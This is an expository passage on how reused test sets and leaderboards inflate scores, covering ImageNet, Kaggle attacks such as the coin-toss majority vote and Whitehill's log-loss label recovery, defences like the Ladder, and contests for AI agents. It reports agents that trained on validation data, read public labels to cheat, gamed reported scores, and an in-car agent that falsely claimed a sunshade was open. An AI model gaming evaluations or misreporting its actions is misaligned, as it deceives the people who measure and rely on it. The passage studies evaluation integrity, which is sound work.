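The calculation assumes independent noise, but versions of one system tend to fail on the same images. If a test set happens to contain unusually many hard pictures of dogs, it lowers all their scores together, and choosing among them cannot undo that. Only the images on which the versions differ leave anything to select. If every pair of versions differs on a fraction *d* of the *n* images, in the sense that one is right and the other wrong, the expected gain is

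gain = *E* · √( *d* / 2*n* )

where *E* is the exact average from the table. Two systems with independent errors of 4.6% would differ on 8.8% of images, which gives the 0.18 points again. If the versions differ on only 1% of images, the best of 200 gains about 0.06.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 well-known ImageNet models in pairs, counting an image as agreement if both models were right or both were wrong. The average agreement was 85%, against 62% if the models had made their mistakes independently. By the formula above, that much similarity would cut the gain by more than a third, to about 0.11 points. These models came from many research groups and were scored only on their first guess. Successive versions from one laboratory are probably more alike, so 0.18 is best read as an upper estimate for simple selection.

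Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models researchers can test on the same data before selecting among them becomes a serious problem. With 50,000 images, standard theory guarantees, with 95% probability, that the scores of 257,397 models will all be within one percentage point of their true values. Accounting for the similarity between models raises the number of models about fourfold. But one percentage point is four times Baidu's lead, and the guarantee covers only models chosen without looking at earlier scores.

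### Why feedback can gain more

Selecting the best of several finished systems gains little because it uses each score only once. A team that builds each new version on the best one so far can add up many small gains that are due to chance. Suppose each small change alters the result on 20 test images and is as likely to break an image as to fix it. Such a change doesn't make the system better, but it will usually raise or lower the score on this particular test by a few images. If the team keeps only the changes that raise the score, it gains 1.8 images per attempt on average. After 200 attempts, each affecting different images, the score has risen by about 350 images, or 0.35 points, though the system is no better. If the team had made the same 200 changes separately to the original system and submitted only the best version, it would have gained about 12 images.

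This example favours the team because it assumes that the server returns exact scores and that the changes do not overlap. It still shows that the possible error grows much faster with the number of submissions, *k*, when researchers use earlier scores to choose their models. Mania and colleagues put that error at up to √(*k* / *n*), compared with around √(log *k* / *n*) when researchers choose the models in advance. The coin-toss attack described earlier exploits the same effect.

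Mania and colleagues compare the strategy behind the larger figure to the common practice of using test scores to choose which models to combine into one system. Baidu's system also combined models. A version of *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) that reported 5.33% describes averaging the predictions of six models trained on images at different scales. A team with 200 test scores could have used them to choose which models to include. It could also have used the validation set, which has no submission limit, and the published record does not establish which it did.

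### A new test set in 2019

Testing models on new images can show whether years of repeated testing have inflated their scores. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected candidate photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and showed them to paid online workers in grids of 48. At least ten workers judged whether each image was an example of its category. The researchers used the share who said yes, which they called the selection frequency, to measure how clear the image was. They chose 10,000 images, ten for each category, with selection frequencies matching those of the original images.

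Every model did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model on the original set fell from 82.9% to 72.2% when scored on its first guess. But the ranking hardly changed. That model slipped from first place to third, the original number four moved up to first, and AlexNet, a famous early network, stayed in 64th. A straight line fitted the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

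Each point gained on the old images came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones. If researchers had been adapting their models to the quirks of the old images, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, and the slope would have been below 1. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder, although they could not rule out overfitting that affected all the models equally.

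They had some direct evidence for this. When they built another set from the same candidates, using only the pictures that workers accepted most often, average accuracy was about two points higher than on the original images. Average accuracy differed by 14 points between the two new sets, even though all the pictures in both had correct labels.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later explained most of the drop. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how clear an image is. Flickr's raw results contain many unclear images, so a high estimate there is often due to chance, whereas ImageNet's images had already passed a filter. Matching the two groups on these estimates therefore lets in too many unclear images from Flickr. With 40 workers per image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the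 new ones, although Recht and colleagues had measured the new ones as slightly clearer. Correcting for this bias left 3.6 (± 1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

These studies are reassuring about ordinary research, but they do not settle the Baidu case. Recht and colleagues replicated the validation set because most researchers had developed their models on it. Its labels are public, so anyone can check a model against them as often as they like. If this unlimited use did little visible damage, honest use of the capped server probably did even less. However, no one replicated the hidden test set in a comparable way, and 10,000 new images would have been too few to examine Baidu's lead. At a top-5 error of 10%, roughly the best model's error on the new images, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.24-point gap between Baidu and Google.

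## Kaggle: a public score during the contest, a private score at the end

The ImageNet server used the same 100,000 images to guide researchers and to decide who held the record, so a score raised by luck still counted. Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that has hosted data-science contests since 2010, uses separate parts of the hidden test data for these two purposes. One part gives each team a public score throughout the contest. The other gives a private score, which decides the prizes and which teams see only after entries close.

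### From upload to final ranking

In the standard format, a team uploads predictions for the whole test set without seeing the correct answers. Kaggle's server scores the predictions on both the public and private parts of the test set but shows only the public score during the contest, which the team can use to choose what to try next. According to *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Kaggle shuffles the two parts together so that entrants should not know which part a question belongs to.

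According to Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*, part of a handbook for entrants, contests on time-ordered data split the test set by date. In some newer contests, Kaggle also withholds the test questions. Entrants see a few samples, and the server swaps in the real set when they submit.

Before the deadline, each team picks a few of its uploads as final entries without knowing their private scores. Teams can easily pick the wrong ones. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) includes one entrant's full record, in which the upload with the best private score, 0.860, had a public score of only 0.844. Choosing by public score would have discarded that upload, because the entrant's highest public scores were between 0.852 and 0.856.

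Entrants on DrivenData, another contest platform, don't have to make this choice. In a forum thread, *Will there be a hidden private test set*, the organisers of one contest explain that they select each team's best upload automatically. One entrant took this to mean the upload with the best private score, and objected that teams could then improve their chances just by submitting more. This is the best-of-many effect from the ImageNet case. Kaggle limits it by letting each team enter only a few uploads in the final ranking.

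A team that tunes its system to the public score can also drop in the ranking when the private score decides the result. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest with close to 2,000 participants on detecting the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle. The team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its system's settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth.

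### How coin tosses can score 60%

Limiting public feedback matters even though the private score decides the prizes, because honest teams rely on the public score to guide their work and dishonest ones have reasons to attack it. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) mentions two such reasons: a false lead may discourage rivals from making a final submission, and labels recovered from the public part of the test set can serve as extra training data.

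Blum and Hardt devised the coin-toss attack described earlier, which works by majority vote. A slightly stronger version, applied to 10,000 public yes-or-no questions, has three steps:

1. Submit 1,000 answer sheets filled in by tossing a coin.
2. Keep the sheets that score above half, and reverse every answer on the rest. A sheet with 49.4% right becomes a sheet with 50.6% right.
3. Answer each question by majority vote among the 1,000 sheets.

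The standard error of a random sheet's score is √(0.25 / 10,000), or 0.5 percentage points. For a normal distribution, the average distance from the mean is √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 standard errors. The sheets' scores therefore differ from 50% by 0.4 points on average, so after the reversals they average 50.4%.

On any one question, each sheet now has a 50.4% chance of being right. The expected number of right votes is 504 out of 1,000, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.25) = 15.8. The majority is right if more than 500 votes are right, and 500 lies about 0.25 standard deviations below the expected number. A normal variable exceeds that point 60% of the time, so the final sheet scores about 60%. For *k* submissions and *n* questions, with *k* well below *n*, the same steps give

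public score ≈ 1/2 + (1/π) · √(*k* / *n*)

Blum and Hardt's original attack discards the worse half of the sheets, which would bring the score to about 57%. The code in Hardt's *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) instead reverses the answers on those sheets, and so uses every sheet.

The final sheet scores about 50% on the private part because the public scores contain no information about those answers. The attacker does not need to know which questions are public. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, with 4,000 public and 8,000 private labels, the public score improved while the private score stayed close to chance.

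A daily limit on submissions slows the attack. At five a day, 1,000 submissions take 200 days, and doubling the gain takes four times as many submissions. Rounding the displayed scores does little to stop the attack, because it still works if they are accurate to within 1/√*n*, which is one percentage point here. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which would begin to hinder the attack only on a test with more than ten billion questions.

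### Reading labels from exact scores

Some scoring rules reveal much more about the correct labels. Many contests ask for probabilities and score them by log-loss, the cross-entropy measure from the Hanabi prediction test, applied here to the correct labels. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, showed that an entrant can choose probabilities so that the score reveals the labels.

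His small example has two images and three possible labels, here called A, B and C. The attacker submits the probabilities e⁻², e⁻¹ and the remainder for the first image, and e⁻⁸, e⁻⁴ and the remainder for the second. The table gives the log-loss for each combination of true labels.

| | Second image is A | Second image is B | Second image is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image is A | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
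| First image is B | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| First image is C | 4.35 | 2.35 | 0.36 |

All nine scores differ, so a log-loss of 3.00 means the first image is A and the second is B. On a larger test, the attacker works through the images in small batches and gives equal probabilities to the unsolved images outside the current batch, which add a known amount to the score.

In 2017, Whitehill used the scores to recover the test labels in a Kaggle contest about cervical cancer screening. The first stage had 512 test images with three possible labels, and the server scored up to five uploads a day on all of them. He recovered every label in fewer than 100 uploads, mostly working on six images at a time. His log-loss was 0.00000 and he ranked fourth of 848, without training a model or downloading the data. With 100 uploads, the majority-vote attack on 512 yes-or-no questions would score only about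 64%.

The organisers based the final ranking on a larger test set, but the 512 images made up a quarter of it. Whitehill submitted equal probabilities for the rest and finished 225th. His submission's log-loss was 0.75 × ln 3, or about 0.82, compared with 1.10 for equal probabilities on every image. He therefore advises organisers to base the final ranking only on examples that the public leaderboard has never scored.

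Rounding is more useful against this attack. Whitehill simulated a contest in which the server scored a fixed 512 of 2,048 images and the attacker did not know which. When scores were given to five decimal places, the attacker inferred 94% of the scored labels correctly. With two decimal places, the attacker inferred 48% correctly, compared with 33% for guessing.

### The Ladder

In the Ladder, Blum and Hardt's alternative to the ordinary leaderboard, the organiser chooses a step size η, such as 0.01, and the server keeps one displayed error rate *R* for each team:

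1. Set *R* to infinity at the start.
2. When an upload arrives, calculate its error rate *E* on the public part.
3. If *E* < *R* − η, replace *R* with *E*, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. Otherwise, leave *R* as it is.
5. Show the team *R*.

If a team's displayed error is 0.20 and η is 0.01, an upload with an error of 0.195 leaves the display unchanged, while an error of 0.187 lowers it to 0.19. Random answer sheets soon stop producing feedback, because each new record makes the next less likely. Only around log *k* of *k* random sheets ever change the displayed error.

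Blum and Hardt measure a leaderboard's accuracy by its largest error at any time, meaning the gap between the displayed value and the true error rate of the team's best upload so far. With a suitable step, this error is, with high probability, at most on the order of

(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3)

The proof counts the possible histories of feedback. The displayed score can improve at most about 1/η times, so a list of when it changed, and to what, describes everything the team has learned from it. That list takes about (1/η) · log *k* bits. This limits how many different uploads the feedback could lead to, so the error from noise is about √(log *k* / (η*n*)). A smaller η reduces the error from rounding but increases the error from noise. The two are equal when η is about (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3).

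For 10,000 public questions, the table compares this bound with the two expressions from the ImageNet case, √(*k*/*n*) for unrestricted feedback and √(log *k* / *n*) for uploads chosen in advance. No leaderboard can improve on the second of these. All three expressions leave out constant factors, so only the growth within each column is meaningful.

| Submissions (*k*) | Unrestricted feedback, √(*k*/*n*) | Ladder, (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3) | Best possible, √(log *k* / *n*) |
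|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The Ladder's guarantee hardly weakens as the number of submissions grows, but it is loose. With a step of about 0.1, the leaderboard would change only when a team improved by about ten percentage points. Blum and Hardt therefore suggest a version without a fixed step, in which a new submission must beat the old one by one standard error of the difference between them. The required improvement is smaller when the two submissions make similar mistakes.

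They tested this version on a real Kaggle contest about predicting the quality of photographs, with 200 teams, 1,785 usable submissions, 3,600 public examples and 8,400 private ones. The rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's. Among the top ten, the sixth and eighth places swapped on the private leaderboard, and the fifth to seventh changed order on the public one. These differences were not statistically significant. But there was little overfitting in this contest, so the test shows only that the Ladder largely preserves a ranking that overfitting has not distorted. The evidence that it resists an attack comes from the simulation with 4,000 public labels, in which it showed only a small bias.

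The Ladder also works less well when a competitor opens extra accounts, because each new account starts a new ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Against a group with 30 accounts, like Baidu's, the organiser would need 30 times as many questions for the same accuracy. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* also reports severe overfitting under the Ladder when the public part of the test is small.

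### Adding noise to the scores

Hardt later found a way to make the Ladder keep giving feedback. His "shifted" majority attack assumes the attacker already knows the answers to some easy questions. The attacker gets these wrong on purpose, then corrects a few at a time while answering the hard questions at random. Each corrected batch improves the score enough to trigger an update, and the exact value displayed shows whether the random answers did better or worse than chance.

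Hardt proved that, because of this, the error of any leaderboard whose updates stay close to the actual score on the public part cannot shrink much faster than 1/*n*^(1/3). His fix, the Shaky Ladder, adds random noise both when it compares an upload with the previous best and when it displays a new score. The error then shrinks at about 1/*n*^0.4, apart from logarithmic factors.

In Hardt's simulations, noise three times as large as the chance variation in a random sheet's score mostly neutralised the plain majority attack. With 10,000 yes-or-no questions, that is 1.5 percentage points. The noise reduces the average advantage of the kept sheets by a factor of √10, so 1,000 submissions would reach about 53% instead of 60%. But if the leading teams in a contest are a few tenths of a point apart, that much noise would make the public ranking nearly useless.

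The Shaky Ladder's noise comes from differential privacy, a mathematical method for answering questions about a dataset while revealing little about any one record. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had already used the method to build a reusable holdout. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes their algorithm, Thresholdout. It compares a model's result on the training data with its result on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing new about the holdout. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, it returns the holdout result with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning results.

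A researcher can use Thresholdout to detect when a model has begun to overfit. It is less well suited to a Kaggle contest, because the organiser cannot tell from a file of test predictions how the model performed on the training data.

### What entrants did in 120 contests

Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) analysed 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, to find out how much adaptive overfitting occurs in practice. Entrants got no feedback from the private part until the end, so the researchers used the private score as an estimate of true performance. If teams had overfitted the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

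The most detailed analysis in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers the 34 contests scored by accuracy. The researchers first plotted each submission's public accuracy against its private accuracy. If overfitting had been widespread, public scores would have kept rising while private scores stalled. In all but one contest, however, the trend was close to the line where the two scores are equal.

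Next they looked at the top 10% of submissions by public score, which are probably the most adapted to the public part. In the four busiest contests, the gaps between public and private scores were at most about one percentage point, and in one of them the private scores were higher. Finally, they calculated how often randomly dividing the same test would produce gaps as large as the real ones. Large gaps were more common than chance would predict, especially among the top submissions. But the busiest contests had so many test examples that even a trivial gap was statistically significant.

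The busiest competition had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public examples. On that many yes-or-no questions, a single attacker making as many random submissions could have reached a public score of about 62%, 12 points above chance. The competition's public and private scores showed no gap close to that size.

Five of the 34 contests had larger average gaps, and the researchers found a likely cause for each. In a contest on detecting surfaces with a robot, the organisers had not divided the data randomly. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings, but from only seven people. In the other three, part of the test data was small, with 90 public examples in one contest and 100 and 209 private examples in the others. A score on 100 examples can have a standard error of five points, so chance alone can explain a sizeable gap. The researchers suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

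For the other 86 contests, which used different scoring rules, the published data were not enough to calculate error bars, but the overall pattern looked similar. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which reviews 15 years of the platform's data, also finds that public and private scores usually move together over time, though both can vary considerably.

Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits on test reuse make results more reliable. Their data cannot settle this, because Kaggle limits how often teams may submit, and entrants had good reason not to chase the public score when they knew the private one would decide the prizes. People may behave differently on a leaderboard with no private part. The researchers also left out changes in rank, because noise alone can reorder teams with similar scores. Rank still matters to entrants, since a half-point gap can decide who gets the prize even if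 it hardly matters to a scientist comparing methods.

### Why there was so little overfitting

Blum and Hardt's explanation is that people already behave much as if they were using the Ladder. A researcher who ignores small changes and keeps only clear improvements learns little about the noise in the test. Mania and colleagues found that models tend to make the same mistakes, which also helps because the scores of similar models differ less by chance, so picking the highest score rewards luck less.

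Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) offer a third explanation in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* and test it with AI agents. They suggest that successful machine-learning methods are simple to describe. If a few words are enough to tell another expert how to build a model, those words cannot contain much information about the quirks of thousands of test examples.

One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, tried up to several hundred models on each of eight tasks, using its validation-set scores as feedback. Another agent summarised the method behind each improvement in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent then tried to reproduce the result from only that summary and the training data. It came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, for 38 of 41 improvements.

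Allouah and Duchi show why the first explanation may not apply to leaderboards with several scores. If the number of criteria is fixed, the necessary test size grows with log *k*, as it would without adaptive submissions. If the number of criteria can grow in proportion to log *k*, the necessary test size grows with √*k*. In their attacks on language-model benchmarks, the attacker saw either feedback on separate tasks or only new overall records. The attacker came first on the reused questions but not on the held-back ones in 95% of trials with the task feedback and 49% with only the overall records.

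### When AI agents enter

Roelofs and colleagues studied people, who have limited time and energy. AI agents can now do the same work, and several research groups measure them on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past Kaggle contests. According to *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026), the benchmark's designers split each contest's original training data into new training and private test sets, and they compare an agent's score with the human leaderboard.

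That comparison is not quite fair, since the agents and the people answered different test questions. *KompeteAI* (Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2025) calls it biased and proposes a benchmark of more recent contests, partly to reduce the chance that a model has already seen the problems. The paper's own agent searches Kaggle for winning solutions to similar tasks, so a good result on an old contest may come partly from the winners' work.

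Bertran and colleagues' experiment gives the most direct evidence on overfitting by agents. The agents could see their validation scores but not the validation examples, and their instructions were neutral. Validation scores and scores on a separate holdout stayed close on all eight tasks, even after hundreds of attempts.

The researchers then replaced the score with a one-bit version of the Ladder, which showed only whether a model had beaten the agent's previous best. On the holdout, these agents did as well as or slightly better than those that saw exact scores. The limited feedback also gives a much more useful guarantee than Blum and Hardt's general bound. With 50 submissions and no more than seven improvements, at most about 14 million feedback histories can lead to the last improvement. On 5,000 examples, this limits the error to 4.7 percentage points with 95% confidence. The observed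 gaps were no more than 1.9 points.

The result was different when agents could read the validation data and were told to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 recorded improvements, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. The agents had often trained on the validation examples.

*Chasing the Public Score* (2026) finds that agents can take such shortcuts even when the user only asks repeatedly for a higher score. In a small trial, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could read the public labels. All ten runs reached 100% on the public part, while accuracy on the hidden private part averaged about 81%. GPT-5.4 first cheated after 1.4 rounds on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 after 3.6. In a larger follow-up experiment with 34 tasks and 13 agents, the agents cheated in 403 runs, according to a summary in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026). More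 capable models cheated more, but an explicit instruction not to use the public labels mostly stopped them.

Kaggle keeps the labels for its public score on the server, so an agent cannot simply copy them. But an agent under pressure to raise its score could write Whitehill's attack in a few minutes, and the tedium of making 100 uploads would not deter it.

Agents also have trouble choosing their final entries. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments on MLE-bench in which picking the final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to agents that game the scores they report and to repeated use of the same validation data. Some of the gap must also be luck, because the best of many test scores is likely to be high partly by chance.

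These experiments suggest that an agent working normally overfits about as little as a person does. They do not cover thousands of agents submitting to one leaderboard. Kaggle's private test data would still protect the result from tuning, but in a very large field, luck would inflate the winning score. If 1,000 equally good teams each made one independent final entry, the winner's private score would be about 3.2 standard errors too high. For systems that are 80% accurate on 10,000 private questions, that is 1.3 percentage points, which is probably more than the real differences between the best teams. If most teams ran the same model, their entries would be more alike and the effect smaller, but luck would still decide the order.

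### PetFinder: labels from outside the contest

A private score is useless if a team can get the private labels elsewhere. In a contest for PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, teams predicted from each animal's listing how quickly it would find a home. About 2,000 teams took part over three months. On 10 April 2019, PetFinder.my (2019) congratulated the winners, who shared RM 100,000, and said it would work with them to put their systems to use.

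In January 2020, Kaggle disqualified the winning team of a pet adoption contest for fraudulently obtaining test data and concealing it, VICE reported. The team had scraped the adoption site, according to Slashdot's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*. Slashdot calls it a $10,000 contest, but the full prize fund was worth about $24,000 at the time, so $10,000 may be the winner's share.

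The test questions described real animals, and information about them was on a public website. Submission limits, rounding and the Ladder control what a team can learn from its scores, but this team did not need the scores. Comparing public and private results, as Roelofs and colleagues did, would not reveal such a case either, because a team with labels for both parts does equally well on both. The organisers could have reduced the risk by testing on animals whose outcomes were not yet known when entries closed.

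## Single submissions and tests made after entries close

Kaggle lets teams tune to a public score and uses private data to correct the final ranking. CAR-bench and PAC1, two contests for AI agents held in 2026, instead gave entrants little or no feedback before the run that counted. CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures, and the K Prize, a contest for programming agents, score entries on material that becomes public only after the deadline.

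### CAR-bench: one scored rehearsal and one final run

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests AI agents as in-car voice assistants. A language model plays the driver. The agent has 58 tools, for jobs such as planning a route or opening the sunroof, and must obey 19 policies. The researchers made some tasks impossible by removing something the agent needs, and it passes these only by admitting that it cannot do what the driver wants. In one published example, the agent had no tool for opening the sunshade, which must be open before the sunroof can open. It opened the sunroof anyway and told the driver that the sunshade was open too.

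CAR-bench has 254 published tasks. For a contest at IJCAI, an international AI conference, the organisers wrote a new hidden set. Each team could submit once on 10 July 2026 and receive scores, then once more on 19 July. Only the second submission decided the ranking.

Each team submits its agent as a Docker image, identified by a code computed from the image's contents, so the team cannot swap in a different agent later. The organisers run the image with their own evaluator, the program that simulates the driver, operates the tools and calculates the score. Teams may not replace or modify the evaluator, so they cannot make the driver more helpful or the marking more lenient. Agents also may not check their own sub-scores during a task and retry until they pass.

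The secrecy of the test tasks is harder to guarantee. An agent has to read the driver's requests to respond to them, although CAR-bench's FAQ says that agents "cannot observe or extract test set tasks". The rules also allow commercial models, so many agents will pass those requests to an outside company. If the organisers let an agent call a model on its own team's server, the team could record every task.

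The two rounds use the same hidden set, according to CAR-bench's starter guide, so the July 10 score is feedback on the final test. A team can gain very little by exploiting a single score. Suppose a team has two equally good agents and submits one of them on July 10. The team enters that agent again if it scores better than expected, and enters the other if it doesn't. The average gain from luck is 1/√(2π), or 0.40 standard errors. If the hidden set has 125 tasks, like the public validation set, an agent that passes 58% of them has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, so the gain is about 1.8 points. It would be smaller if the two agents failed on similar tasks.

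The limit of one submission per round also depends on who counts as a team. People may join several CAR-bench teams, but if two teams with a shared member submit very similar agents, the worse one becomes ineligible for awards. This stops a group from winning two prizes with one agent, but the group still gets the better of two scores. HIPC's *Submission Rules & Eligibility*, for a contest on labelling cell data, is more permissive. Each team may submit only once, but a group with several methods may register each attempt as a separate team.

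### PAC1: two hours without scores

BitGN runs online contests in which agents do simulated office work. In its *PAC1 Personal & trustworthy agents*, the agent works for a fictional man called Miles. It searches his files, messages and invoices, carries out requests and must ignore malicious instructions hidden in the documents. The scoring covers the agent's actions and their effects as well as its reply.

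Entrants could practise with feedback before the test. On 11 April 2026, between 13:00 and 15:00 Vienna time, they ran their agents on 104 tasks without seeing any scores. Each entrant could make several runs but had to nominate one for the main ranking before knowing its score.

Without scores, entrants cannot tune their agents to the marking. Under the nomination rule, an entrant who makes ten runs does not automatically get credit for the luckiest one. The short window discourages entrants from solving the tasks by hand, since one person would have 69 seconds for each. But PAC1 agents run on the entrants' own computers, so entrants can see the tasks. An entrant could read the record of a first run, correct an obvious mistake and run the agent again before 15:00.

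The results roughly show how much the nomination rule matters. BitGN's *Operation Pangolin* (2026) describes an agent that tied for first place with 87 points in its nominated run. Another of its runs scored 92, the highest in a separate table of best scores. BitGN's *PAC1 Filesystem Agent* (2026) describes the agent that placed sixth in the main ranking with 83. The co-winner's two runs therefore differed by five points, while only four points separated first place from sixth. If both runs used the same version of the agent, chance could easily have changed the order of the leading entries.

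After the contest, BitGN left the tasks open for practice with feedback. New runs appear on a live leaderboard, while the contest ranking stays frozen. BitGN's *Codex CLI + 100-Line Harness + Rules Evolution* (2026) describes how one entrant used the open tasks to improve an agent that had scored 83 and 84 in its blind runs. A second program analyzed the failed tasks, proposed changes to the agent's written instructions and tested them one at a time. The agent eventually scored 104 out of 104.

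The entrant tried to write general rules rather than answers to particular tasks, so some of the improvement is probably real. But the perfect score was on the same tasks that guided the changes, and only a test on new tasks could show how much of the improvement would carry over. BitGN writes new tasks for each contest. Its *ECOM1 Agentic e-commerce* contest used the same format on 30 May 2026, with 100 tasks in a simulated shop and a three-hour blind window.

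### When the only run fails

A team that gets no feedback may not notice a simple bug until the contest is over. BitGN's *Codex-on-Rails* (2026) describes the other PAC1 co-winner, which missed 17 tasks. In seven of them, it did most of the work correctly, including finding the right recipient and invoices, but saved the email with an invalid header. With valid headers, it could have scored 94 and won outright. The format was part of the task, so the marking was fair, but a few scored runs would probably have exposed the problem.

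In CAR-bench, an agent that stops responding fails only the current trial, and the evaluator moves on. But an agent must succeed in three trials to pass a task, so if 1% of trials time out at random, it loses about 3% of the tasks it would otherwise have passed. A complete crash is worse. A team whose agent crashes on 10 July has nine days to repair it, but the rules do not mention a rerun for a team whose agent crashes on 19 July.

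Teams can catch many of these faults in advance in practice environments. CAR-bench's starter guide recommends testing an agent in a short run on one task of each type, then on the full validation set, then inside Docker, and finally as the published image with settings like those of the official run. AH2AC2's practice server also lets teams find bugs before their scored run.

Some contests return a score from other data to help entrants find bugs. In a forum thread about a medical-imaging contest, *Why is it mandatory to upload a PDF file during submission?*, the organisers explain that entrants get no feedback on the test set, only a validation score meant to reveal bugs. They warn that tuning to this score may lower the test score. One entrant complained of having to submit five methods blind and saw "no scientific merit" in the arrangement. Blind submission is a real drawback for someone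 who wants to learn which method works, even if it makes the final comparison more reliable.

A practice run may still differ from the official one. In *Submission failed, stderr does not show anything* (2026), entrants in the AI for Industry Challenge report failed submissions with empty error logs. One of them downloaded the submitted image again and ran it locally without trouble. Organisers of hidden tests have a reason to limit logs, since a program could print the questions into them, but a team with no logs has little chance of finding the fault.

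Organisers can also decide that failed runs do not count. In the development phase of a game-playing contest, AIcrowd's *Challenge Rules* allowed three successful submissions every 24 hours, so a crash did not use up a submission. The same rule would be risky in a contest with one scored run, because a team could program its agent to crash whenever it seemed to be doing badly. An organiser could prevent this by allowing a rerun only when the agent fails before it receives its first task.

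Sometimes the organisers are at fault. The organisers of a 2022 contest on recommender systems reopened final submissions for a week after a problem with the test set came to light. Landia (2022), in *Questions regarding final code/prediction submission re-opening for a week*, told entrants that every team could submit again, with improvements as well as fixes. This was simple and treated all teams alike, though it also gave them an extra week to work on their systems.

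### CASP: predictions before the structures are public

Even a perfectly guarded test set can leak before the contest begins, as the PetFinder labels did. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, avoids most of this risk by using answers that are not yet public. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Researchers can easily read the chain's sequence, but measuring its shape takes difficult laboratory work.

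CASP takes place every two years, and the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17* describes the 2026 round. The organisers asked laboratories for proteins and other large molecules whose structures the laboratories were about to determine. The organisers released the sequences between late April and the end of July, and teams had until 31 August to submit predicted structures. As the laboratories finished their measurements, independent assessors compared the predictions with the experimental results. Assessors may not compete in the part of the contest they judge. In the previous round, in 2024, over 100 research groups submitted more than 120,000 predictions for more than 150 targets.

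A model cannot have trained on a structure that nobody has published, but the laboratory that determined it might present it at a conference or publish it early. The Protein Structure Prediction Center therefore asks laboratories to block public access to any structural information about a protein once CASP has chosen it. A laboratory can also deposit its structure in the Protein Data Bank, the main public archive, and delay its release, currently by eight weeks.

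Existing data can still make a target easy. If a new protein is closely related to one with a known structure, a program can copy much of the answer. CASP17 therefore looked for targets without close relatives in several of its categories. Angulo and colleagues describe a similar problem in private exams based on published medical cases.

CASP also controls how much information teams have. Many proteins work in groups, and the number of copies of each chain affects the group's overall shape. In 2026 the organisers released these targets first without the copy numbers and then again with them. Assessors can compare the two sets of predictions to estimate how much that information helps.

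There is also some protection against technical mistakes. The organisers tested their connections to automated prediction servers two weeks before the first targets appeared. According to the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *Target List*, categories that require many predictions have an early deadline, typically two days before the final one. Within a few hours of the early deadline, teams learn about any formatting errors, but nothing about accuracy, and can submit again. A similar check might have made the PAC1 co-winner's seven emails unnecessary.

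### The K Prize: new software issues after the deadline

The K Prize applies the same idea to programming. It is based on SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives an AI agent a real problem report, or "issue", from a software project on GitHub. The agent has to change the code, and the evaluation runs the tests that came with the original human fix.

SWE-bench and the projects it draws on are public. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that scores on a human-checked subset increasingly depended on how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. *Konwinski Prize* (Konwinski, 2024) had already pointed out that hiding the test set would not be enough, because most models train on the same public projects. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, offered $1 million for the first open-source AI to score above 90% on a version of the benchmark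 without this problem.

Teams submitted their systems through Kaggle. After entries closed, the organisers collected new GitHub issues and ran the frozen systems on them. No system could have been trained on the issues or their fixes, because neither was available before the deadline. A system could still have been trained on the project's older code, but a programmer working on the project would also know that code.

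The method creates one new risk. An entrant could write an issue that its frozen system can solve, open it in a public project and hope the organisers select it. This would be hard to do often, because the project's maintainers would have to accept a fix before the issue could be selected, but on a small test even a few planted issues would help the entrant.

Konwinski (2025) reports in *K Prize round one closed; what's next* that the first round closed on 12 March 2025 with 616 teams. ITC.ua's *The winner of the world's first vibecoding tournament solved only 7.5%* quotes his announcement of the result on 24 July. The winner, a solo developer from Brazil, fixed 9 of 120 issues and received $50,000. Konwinski wrote in March 2025 that work on the next phase had begun, but no second-round results appear to have followed by December 2026.

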